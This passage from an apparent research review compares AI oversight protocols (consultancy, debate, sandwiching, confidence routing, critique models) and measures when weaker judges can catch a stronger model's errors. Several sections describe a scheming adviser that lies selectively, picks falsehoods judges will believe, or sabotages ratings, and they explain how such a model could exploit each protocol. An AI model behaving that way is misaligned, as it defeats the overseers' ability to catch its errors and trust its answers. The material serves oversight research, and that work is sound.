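In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues for the harder baseline. The post considers an adviser that may be scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims and would mislead the judge if it could. Roger proposes letting the adviser choose its own answer, but first training it with rewards based on how convincing the judge finds its case. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood, the adviser gets the most reward by choosing the truth, whatever its aims. After training, the overseer accepts the answer the adviser chooses.

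Roger points out that assigned consultancy depends on the same condition. If true answers are no easier to argue for than false ones, a judge who listens to an adviser with an assigned answer cannot do better than chance. Assigned consultancy is safer only in that case, because the judge is still right half the time, while a scheming adviser who chooses its own answer could be wrong every time. But an overseer who knew that arguments were useless for a question could do just as well by tossing a coin.

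The post also describes cases where open consultancy would beat debate. In one, the truth is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is very noisy. If the average advantage is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, and the noise is normally distributed and independent for each side, the truth wins a given debate about 56% of the time. An adviser trained on many such questions learns that the truth is more convincing on average and argues for it every time. This assumes that the adviser cannot predict the noise and that hearing two arguments together does not change how convincing each one is, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic.

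Another case is a question that only a long calculation can settle. An adviser that can choose which answer to defend can do the calculation first and then defend the result. If the answer is assigned, the adviser has less reason to work through the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result would contradict the answer it has to defend.

Akbir Khan, the lead author of the 2024 debate study, objected in a comment on *Open consultancy* that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. An AI could give plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one if they heard it alone. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and each side can attack the other's reasoning. If single advisers can make falsehoods as convincing as truths, Roger's condition fails, and a scheming adviser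 with a free choice will exploit every such question. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very smart AIs, but thought that only experiments could show when and on which tasks the difference starts to matter.

Julian Michael defended the even split in another comment. He said he intended assigned consultancy for comparing how much useful information each protocol gives a supervisor, not for answering real questions. If an adviser is 90% accurate, the judge can reach 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, but cannot do this with debaters whose answers are assigned. Michael thinks the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate, in which the model also chooses its answer. He added that overseers might concentrate on cases where a model tends to err, which would bring its odds of being right back towards even.

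Roger accepted this and called the assigned version a "debugging baseline", useful to researchers who want to make debate work. Someone who wants the best way to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative, which will usually let the expert choose which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy for their 2026 experiments because forcing an adviser to defend an answer it rejects makes the baseline artificially weak.

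Each position seems right about the question it addresses. But assigned consultancy tests a dishonest adviser less severely than "worst case" suggests. The experimenter decides when the adviser lies, regardless of how easy the lie is to defend. A real schemer could be honest on most questions and lie only where it expected to succeed. Current training also makes models reluctant or clumsy liars, as GPT-4 was in 2023. A study of dishonest advice should therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the adviser is right and cases where it is wrong, and ideally train the advisers to persuade.

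Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY if the adviser was trained by reinforcement learning. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues do not settle this forecast. In their open consultancy, a weak judge ruled on the adviser's answer, but Roger commented that he had suggested trusting the adviser once it was trained.

### Judges who believe almost everything

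The credulous judge in the table above resembles a real one. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) said that the AI judge in the study by Khan and colleagues believed the arguing consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge can be right at most about 60% of the time, because even if it accepted every right answer, it would have to accept 80% of the wrong ones to average 90%.

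The AI judge actually scored 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. The judge's habit of agreeing therefore guaranteed at least 16 points of debate's 22-point lead. This habit does much less harm in a debate, because the judge cannot agree with both sides. Debate's ten-point lead with human judges is a better estimate of how much an opponent helps a reasonably sceptical judge.

Judges' tendency to agree with consultants also makes the best-known trend in that study harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive and less accurate as consultants did. The researchers explain that honest consultants were already convincing, so the selection mostly helped the dishonest ones. This is a real danger of one-sided advice,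 but some decline is inevitable when half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. As a judge's acceptance of the consultant's answer approaches 100%, accuracy must approach 50%. Greater persuasiveness has no such built-in effect in a debate between two copies of a model, because the judge always accepts one copy's answer and rejects the other's.

Researchers can train the judge to be less agreeable, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time before they had trained any consultant to persuade it. They trained the judge on human verdicts from the 2023 and 2024 studies so that it would treat a consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong. Afterwards it accepted even their most persuasive consultant's answers only about half the time. Debate still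 beat assigned consultancy, but by nine points instead of 22. The debaters in this study were much smaller models, so the judge's training may not explain the whole reduction.

A judge with this training is well prepared for assigned consultancy but would be too suspicious of an adviser that is usually right. Roger still recommends similar training for judges whose verdicts serve as rewards. A judge who learned that the adviser nearly always chooses correctly would give it the highest score every time, leaving the adviser nothing to learn from.

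Traits other than scepticism towards the adviser also matter. When Carro and colleagues assigned Claude Sonnet 4 a true or false belief, its average accuracy changed little under either protocol, because increases in some cases offset decreases in others.

| Judge's assigned belief | Before → after consultancy | Before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91.41% → 93.43% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13.13% → 8.08% |

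A single adviser drew some judges away from their initial belief, whether it was true or false. When an opponent argued the other side, judges moved slightly further towards what they already believed. For this model, adding an opponent made judges less likely to abandon a correct belief because of bad advice, but also less likely to give up a false one because of good advice.

### A separate case for each answer

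In debate, unlike in assigned consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the cases directly, and sees the advisers respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues designed two stronger baselines to separate the effects of these differences.

In ensembled consultancy, the experimenter runs two separate consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, and averages the judge's probabilities. This corrects for a judge who is too agreeable. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a 90% chance after hearing the case for it, and the wrong answer an 80% chance after hearing the case for that one. In single consultancies, the judge would accept whichever answer was argued and be right half the time. The average probability for the right answer is (90% + 20%)/2 = 55%, so the ensemble picks it. Both answers get a case, as in debate, but the judge never reads the two cases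 together.

In double consultancy, two consultants write without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both cases together before giving one verdict. Double consultancy matches debate in the number of speeches, the sides heard and the opportunity to compare them, and it uses a similar amount of computing. Debate adds direct rebuttal, so any lead it has over double consultancy comes from that. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, rebuttal added little, since double consultancy closed most of debate's lead.

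They also trained the advisers for different goals, the consultants to persuade a judge who hears only one side and the debaters to beat an opponent. Training against an opponent could produce better arguments even if no debater ever rebutted anything, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one. To fully isolate the effect of rebuttal, an experimenter would use the same model in both protocols and change only whether each adviser sees what the other has written.

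Jiang and colleagues ran an experiment close to that design. Their weak judges did better when the two models argued separately than when they debated, so rebuttal appears to have hurt the judges' performance.

A debate uses two models and a consultancy uses one, so a comparison between them also needs to control for compute. Elasky and colleagues ran a version with two independent consultants for this reason. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's text allowance, which equalises how much the judge can read but does not give the judge a second point of view.

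### What a win over each baseline supports

Zhang and colleagues attribute debate's usual lead over consultancy to requiring the consultant to defend a wrong answer in half of the sessions. Beating each of the other baselines would support a different claim.

| If debate beats | The result supports the claim that |
|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | hearing both sides is better than hearing one adviser who is as likely to be wrong as right |
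| Ensembled consultancy | debate offers more than a separate hearing for each answer |
| Double consultancy | the advisers' replies to each other help, or training against an opponent improves their arguments |
| Open consultancy | debate is a better use of this strong model than letting it choose and defend an answer |

The human experiments support the claim about assigned consultancy, mainly for judges who cannot see the source text. They do not show that people need rebuttal, because none of them included double consultancy. They also do not show that debate would improve on open consultancy, where an ordinary chatbot gives its own best answer. Open consultancy becomes harder to beat as models improve, because a more accurate model raises its score even when the judge is no better at catching the model's mistakes.

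## Matching or beating the strong model

Open consultancy is hard to beat because a judge can reach the deference baseline just by agreeing with the consultant. A protocol with a large uplift can still score below that baseline.

Researchers who compare protocols with the strong model use three different standards. Suppose a judge scores 60% alone, the model scores 88% and a human expert scores 95%. A protocol matches the model if it brings the judge to 88%, which the judge could also reach by always agreeing with the model. It beats both parties if the judge using it scores higher than either the judge or the model alone. Here that means above 88%, which the judge cannot reach by always agreeing. The protocol reaches expert level at 95%, so a score of 90% would beat both parties but fall short of the expert. On a task where no expert outscores the model, though, a judge could reach expert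 level just by deferring to the model.

### Sandwiching

The expert standard goes back to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra began with the observation that GPT-3, a language model, was trained on a vast amount of medical text but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. To study how people could get such a model to do its best work, Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which people less capable than the model try to reproduce the judgments of people more capable than it.

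In one of Cotra's examples, researchers first train a model to write short programs, using feedback from expert software engineers. They then look for a way for people who cannot code to train an equally good model. The other examples are long answers about subjects such as physics, and translation supervised by people who barely know one of the two languages. The target in each case is the model's performance under expert supervision, which may be better than what either the model or the experts can do alone.

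A commenter on the post said the less capable group must train the model without any data from the experts, and Cotra agreed that this was a major goal that deserved more emphasis. Otherwise the method might work only because of the experts, who will be no help with a model that surpasses them. The same commenter doubted that experiments alone would solve the problem, and compared it to that of a business owner who knows no law and has to get a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter argued that people have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who is also a legal expert would still usually get a much better contract.

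Bowman and colleagues ran the first trial of the idea, in a simplified form. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests ranging from school to professional level. Another five answered QuALITY questions, with a five-minute limit, about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant and a different 100 without it.

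| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant beat both the assistant alone and people without it, but did not reach expert level. Individuals using the assistant scored about 18 points higher than it did when it answered directly, but only about 10 points higher when it reasoned through each question 20 times and a scoring model picked the best attempt. The stronger version is the fairer deference baseline, since anyone planning to rely on the model would use it that way.

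The participants did well partly because they found ways to tell when the assistant was wrong. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On the story questions they asked for quotations and looked them up.

Real overseers would have a harder time. Bowman and colleagues revealed the right answer after every question, so participants could see which tactics worked, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. The researchers also excluded one person from each group for performing too well alone. These two scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, better than the assistant's best results. Excluding them kept the participants weaker than the model, as sandwiching requires, but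 it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

Sandwiching also requires participants to know when they have succeeded, and they did this poorly. When the four-person vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on stories.

Expert performance also stops being a usable standard once the model is better than every expert. Cotra argued that if a technique lets less capable people reproduce more capable people's judgments, in many subjects and at many skill levels, it has a good chance of still working when a model becomes slightly more capable than the best humans. No sandwiching experiment can check this directly. Cotra conceded that the proposal was not designed for a model that behaves well in training and turns harmful later.

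### The break-even condition

Bowman and colleagues' assistant was wrong on about a third of the questions even at its best, so the participants had many errors to correct. A judge working with a more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more opportunities to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Let *p* be the strong model's accuracy and *a* the share of its right answers that the judge accepts. Let *b* now stand for the share of its wrong answers that the judge overrules. If each question has two possible answers, then

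accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The judge beats the model when this is greater than *p*. Subtracting *pa* from both sides gives (1 − *p*)*b* > *p*(1 − *a*), which means that the judge corrects more errors than they introduce. Rearranging gives

*b*/(1 − *a*) > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side is the judge's overruling ratio, meaning how many times more likely the judge is to overrule a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the model's odds of being right.

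In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the judge overruled 50% of the model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of 5. The model was right 88% of the time, so the judge needed a ratio of at least 0.88/0.12, or 7.33, to match it. With the other rate unchanged, the judge would have broken even by overruling about 73% of the wrong answers or only 6.8% of the right ones.

| Model's accuracy | Overruling ratio needed | Errors the judge must catch, if they overrule 10% of right answers | Right answers the judge can afford to overrule, if they catch 50% of errors |
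|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 15% | 33.3% |
| 71% | 2.45 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| 84% | 5.25 | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| 88% | 7.33 | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 19 | impossible | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible | 0.5% |

A judge who overrules one right answer in ten cannot beat a model that is more than 90.9% accurate, even by catching every error. Raising the model's accuracy from 88% to 99% makes the required ratio more than 13 times as high. With more than two possible answers, the task is harder still, because the judge may replace a wrong answer with another wrong one. In that case, *b* should include only the errors that the judge replaces with the right answer.

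The condition also shows why a weaker judge cannot beat the model by always voting for their own opinion. Suppose the judge ignores the model and is right equally often whether the model is right or wrong. Then *a* and *b* both equal the judge's unaided accuracy, and the judge beats the model only if that accuracy is higher than the model's. To beat the model, a weaker judge has to know when to defer to it and when not to.

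### When the AI chooses its side

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used sessions they had already run to test how judges respond to a strong model's own choices. They treated the answer the strong model gave when asked directly as its choice. They then kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched that choice. In the debates, they called the debater who defended the model's choice the protagonist and tracked how often that debater won.

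To beat the strong model, a judge would have needed an overruling ratio above 7.33 on questions with a hidden article (where the model was 88% accurate), 5.25 on other text questions (84%) and 2.45 on image questions (71%). But in open consultancy the judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, which puts their ratio close to 1. A judge like this can become more accurate only by agreeing with the consultant more often, and is most accurate when it always agrees.

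Open debate made judges side with the strong model's choice less often than open consultancy did. They were much better at rejecting the choice when it was wrong, but they also rejected somewhat more of its right answers. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either protocol, while weaker judges did worse with open debate.

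The break-even condition helps explain how debate could expose many more errors without improving accuracy. Suppose that adding an opponent leads the judge to reject 5 more of every 100 right answers. If the model is 88% accurate, the opponent has to expose about 37 more of every 100 wrong answers to offset those rejections. If the model is 71% accurate, about 12 would be enough.

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from forcing the opponent to disagree, since it had to argue for a falsehood whenever the protagonist was right. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they agreed, and thought this might improve accuracy further. A critic that objects only when it finds a problem should mislead the judge less often.

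Their results also qualify the earlier comparison of credulous and discerning judges, which assumed that a judge catches the same share of falsehoods whoever chooses them. Judges were less accurate against a wrong consultant in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a strong model gets harder questions wrong, whereas an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. A judge's accuracy against assigned falsehoods therefore overstates the share of the model's own errors that the judge would catch.

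### Teams of people and AI

A much larger body of research compares people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of the teams, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a judge does in an oversight protocol.

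The average combines two opposite results. Teams did better than either member alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection shows this especially well, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, so the team beat the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, this is a problem for oversight, which is most needed where the AI is better than people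 at the task.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. A follow-up on generative AI by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in a set of 420 papers that barely overlapped with the earlier one. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. However, extraction errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern by accident.

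Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a score for the AI working alone. The other 91% could show uplift but not whether the person should have deferred to the AI.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

Teams did better in the 2026 analysis when people and AI divided the work. One way to divide it is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the rest.

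In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. An AI rater and paid human raters each labelled the sentences accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater searched the web and produced 50 verdicts per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that matched that answer. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters.

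The researchers then replaced the AI's verdict with the human vote wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On the 280 sentences this affected, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people were about 11 points more accurate. Accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%, higher than either the AI or people achieved alone. People could contribute because the AI was much weaker on these sentences, where its odds of being right were only 1.5, compared with about 7.1 on the whole set.

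Jain and colleagues also gave the raters parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped most. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong, though the second increase could be chance. Raters with this evidence had an overruling ratio of about 3.1, which was twice what they needed on these sentences but less than half what they would have needed on the whole set. Using their majority vote raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

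Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. A simple form of debate, in which two AI write-ups argued for opposite verdicts, made no significant difference in either case.

This is among the best evidence that weaker judges can improve on a stronger AI, with two reservations. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used for scoring, which probably inflates the gain a little. Seeing the evidence also stopped helping individual raters as they gained practice. By a later round, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing still worked, and reached 90.3% with unaided raters.

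The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which is not the case on every task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, people scored 49.9% by majority vote, and the best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones. A routing rule would therefore miss many of the cases that matter most for safety.

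Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where its confidence was lowest. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. People matched the model mostly by agreeing with it when it was right. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on the questions it got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

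In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks where people could contribute more. They selected eight datasets, including unsafe plans by AI agents and lies by AI systems, on which both people and models still made many mistakes. Groups of three people worked without help, with three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, or with a list of subtasks from Gemini, many already filled in. The overruling ratios below follow from the accuracies Shi and colleagues report.

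| | People right when the model was right | People right when the model was wrong | Overruling ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Candidate answers, compared with Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Subtasks, compared with Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Both kinds of help brought people's answers closer to Gemini's, whether Gemini was right or wrong. With candidate answers, people fell further below Gemini's accuracy. With subtasks, they scored 64.5% against Gemini's 63.4%, a margin that could be chance, but they corrected only 22% of Gemini's errors, compared with 36% without help. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Some of the change may have other causes, because Shi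 and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of the help.

A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answers and those of unaided people would have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points more than Sonnet alone. Nobody has found a rule that comes close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, those rules scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source.

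### Is deference a fair standard?

The main objection to the deference baseline is that deferring catches none of the model's errors, so it is not oversight. The baseline also measures the model's accuracy on test questions that the model was presumably trying to answer correctly, and that accuracy is a poor guide to a model that lies selectively. Jain and colleagues would keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate, partly because an AI rater capable of scheming might sabotage the ratings.

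The reply is that people will ignore a judge who lowers accuracy. In the example with 1,000 questions, the judge corrected 60 errors and introduced 88. A company that noticed this would be tempted to stop consulting the judge, and the protocol would then catch no lies. Vaccaro and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024. They wrote that people who discuss the potential of human-AI teams usually assume the team will beat the human and the AI each working alone, because otherwise they would use the better of the two. They mentioned exceptions where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

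The Gemini results show that the choice between these positions can matter in practice. People with subtasks were slightly more accurate than the deference baseline, and people without help were slightly less accurate, but the people without help caught far more of the model's errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the version that misses more of those errors.

The developer could instead weight the two kinds of mistake by the harm they do. If accepting a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the judge is worth having when

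*b*/(1 − *a*) > *p*/(*c*(1 − *p*)).

The judge in the example has a ratio of 5 and would need 7.33 if both mistakes were equally bad, so the protocol becomes worthwhile once *c* exceeds about 1.5. The true value of *c* could be far higher for a model that writes security software, but it is probably close to 1 for one that suggests film titles.

A developer may also doubt that the model will be as accurate in use as it was in testing. A judge with a ratio of 5 beats deference whenever the model's accuracy is below 83.3%. If the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 50%, deference would score 50% and the judge would score 70%. The protocol therefore protects against a large drop in accuracy, but it scores 2.8 points below deference while the model stays at 88%. This calculation is too generous to the judge if the model is dishonest, because it assumes that the judge would still catch half of the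 wrong answers. A deceptive model would choose lies the judge was likely to believe. Judges did worse against the errors that Kenton and colleagues' model made on its own than against falsehoods assigned to it, even though that model was not trying to deceive anyone.

The reply is also weaker if the judge does not make the final decision. Suppose the developer in the example sends every question on which the judge and the model disagree to an expert. They disagree on 148 of the 1,000 questions, and the model is wrong on 60 of these, or 41%, compared with 12% overall. If the expert answers all 148 correctly, accuracy rises to 94%, six points above the model. The judge was less accurate than simply deferring to the model, but still saves the expert from reading the other 852 answers, 60 of which remain wrong.

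## When a critique helps

A judge can overrule a strong model only after noticing a problem in its answer. Debate and critiques both supply objections, but a critique is written once and gets no reply, so it takes less work to produce and read than several rounds of debate.

The result of a critique experiment depends on its baseline as much as a debate result does. If reviewers do better with a critique than without it, the critique improved their work. But the critic might have scored just as well alone, so a study must also test the critic without a reviewer before it can credit the reviewer. Comparing the critique with a full debate on the same answers shows whether the later speeches are worth adding. Only a comparison with a method that uses the same amount of computing, such as a majority vote over more attempts, can show that the gain came from the criticism itself.

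### Flaws in summaries

In an early test by Saunders and colleagues in 2022, the main baseline was a reviewer without a critique. Reviewers read a summary of one aspect of a text and listed every flaw they could find. Some also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These reviewers found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers without help. They also rated those summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

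Reviewers who see many critiques may adopt false ones, so a longer list of flaws is not necessarily better. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked people to write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw and to record what it was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

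This is good evidence that reviewers did better with the critiques than alone, although the largest increase was in the number of minor flaws they found. What the reviewers added to the critiques is less clear, because they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. In 2022 the critic was not yet good enough to replace the reviewers, since raters found its critiques substantially less helpful than human ones.

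### Bugs found and bugs invented

Two years later, a model critic had overtaken people on at least one measure. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so that raters could check whether a critique had caught it. A second test set contained natural bugs, made by ChatGPT and spotted by an earlier rater. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed the code. Some worked alone and took about 50 minutes per answer, while others started from CriticGPT's comments.

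| Measure | Reviewer alone | CriticGPT alone | Reviewer with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught | Fewest | Many more | About as many as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |
| How often raters preferred the critique to a lone reviewer's (natural bugs) | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

A human reviewer working with CriticGPT catches about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so the person looks unnecessary by that measure. A reviewer working alone invents the fewest bugs. Raters' preferences for CriticGPT and the team are too close to separate the two.

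The case for the team depends on combining the first two measures. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT list more or fewer problems, and longer lists contained both more real bugs and more false ones. At the same rate of false claims, the team's critiques were more complete than those the models wrote alone. The reviewers achieved this mainly by deleting CriticGPT's comments, and they seldom added their own. Deleting comments removes invented bugs but cannot catch a bug that CriticGPT missed.

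The lone reviewers may also have been an easy baseline. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and less because they didn't know particular code libraries or because the bugs were hard. Reviewers told to list as many possible problems as CriticGPT did would probably have caught more bugs, but also reported more that didn't exist.

Another test used ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison is biased in favor of the critiques, because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group, while the 6% seems to describe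 "flawless" answers in general. A fairer baseline would be a second rater who reads the same flagged answers without the critique.

Uplift measures the accuracy of a verdict, which none of the measures above do. McAleese and colleagues tested that accuracy separately. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this is because they sampled many solutions to find such pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early critic, whereas the finished CriticGPT searched through 28 candidate critiques for each answer.

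OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, stated that people with the model's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another trainer preferred the assisted critique in 60% of comparisons. A reader could easily mistake the figure for a gain in accuracy, which the contest experiment had not found.

By late 2025 OpenAI was using a code reviewer that could run programs and read a whole project. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment and give a rule for trading real bugs against invented ones. Suppose that a comment is right with probability *p*. It saves *S* if it is right, costs *V* to check either way, and does further harm *F* if it is wrong. The comment is worth making if

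*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0, which means *p* > (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that would save two hours of repairs is worth making if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. A comment on style that would save 10 minutes needs more than a 75% chance.

For the deployed reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues accepted more missed bugs to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop reading a reviewer's comments when too many are wrong. For critics that score a model's code during training, they prefer fewer missed bugs, even with more false alarms. Which of two critics is better could therefore depend on the use.

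### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain why, and its critique can pass on only the flaws it can explain. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues devised a way to compare detecting flaws with explaining them on one scale. A model writes two answers to a question. In one condition, the model picks the better answer using its own estimate of whether each contains a flaw. In the other, it critiques both answers, a person judges how serious the valid criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins. The baseline for both conditions is the average quality of a single answer. If the model's own picks are better than those based on its critiques, it has detected flaws that it did not explain.

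On summaries, picks based on the model's own estimates were better than picks based on critiques, by about the same margin at every model size. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between the flaws they could detect and the flaws they could explain did not shrink. On addition and reading-comprehension problems, critiques led to better picks. This may be because checking each critique filters out false objections, while the model's own estimate is not checked.

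McAleese and colleagues considered the same comparison for code and trained detectors to recognise programs with inserted bugs. They looked at the tenth of cases in which their largest detector was most confidently wrong, and critics caught the bug in about 54% of those. A detector's score therefore doesn't reliably limit what a critic can find. McAleese and colleagues left measuring the gap between the two to later work.

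### One critique against a full debate

In their 2026 experiments on programming problems and grid puzzles, Elasky and colleagues compared a single critique with a full debate. Their critic is a second copy of the strong model. It labels the proposed answer right or wrong and explains why, so the critic can also be scored on its own.

The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score is 2*c*/(2*c* + *e*), where *c* is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly and *e* is the judge's total number of mistakes. The scores below are calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-35B judging code by the larger Qwen3.5-122B.

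| Per 1,000 proposed answers | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 103 | 176 |
| Mistaken verdicts | 195 | 121 |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Accuracy rises by 7.4 points, from 80.5% to 87.9%, while macro-F1 rises by about 14 points. The gain is larger in macro-F1 because debate mostly helped the judge reject wrong answers. Only about a quarter of the answers were wrong, but the "incorrect" verdict counts for half of macro-F1.

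Accuracy, also calculated from the reported error rates, allows comparison with all the main baselines except equal computing. "Critic alone" means accepting the critic's label without consulting the judge.

| Strong model and judge | Judge, answer only | Judge, open consultancy | Judge, one critique | Judge, full debate | Critic alone | Macro-F1 gain, debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
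| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 78% | 81% | 89% | 88% | 89% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 76% | 81% | 91% | 92% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 63% | 70% | 80% | 81% | 78% | +15.7 |
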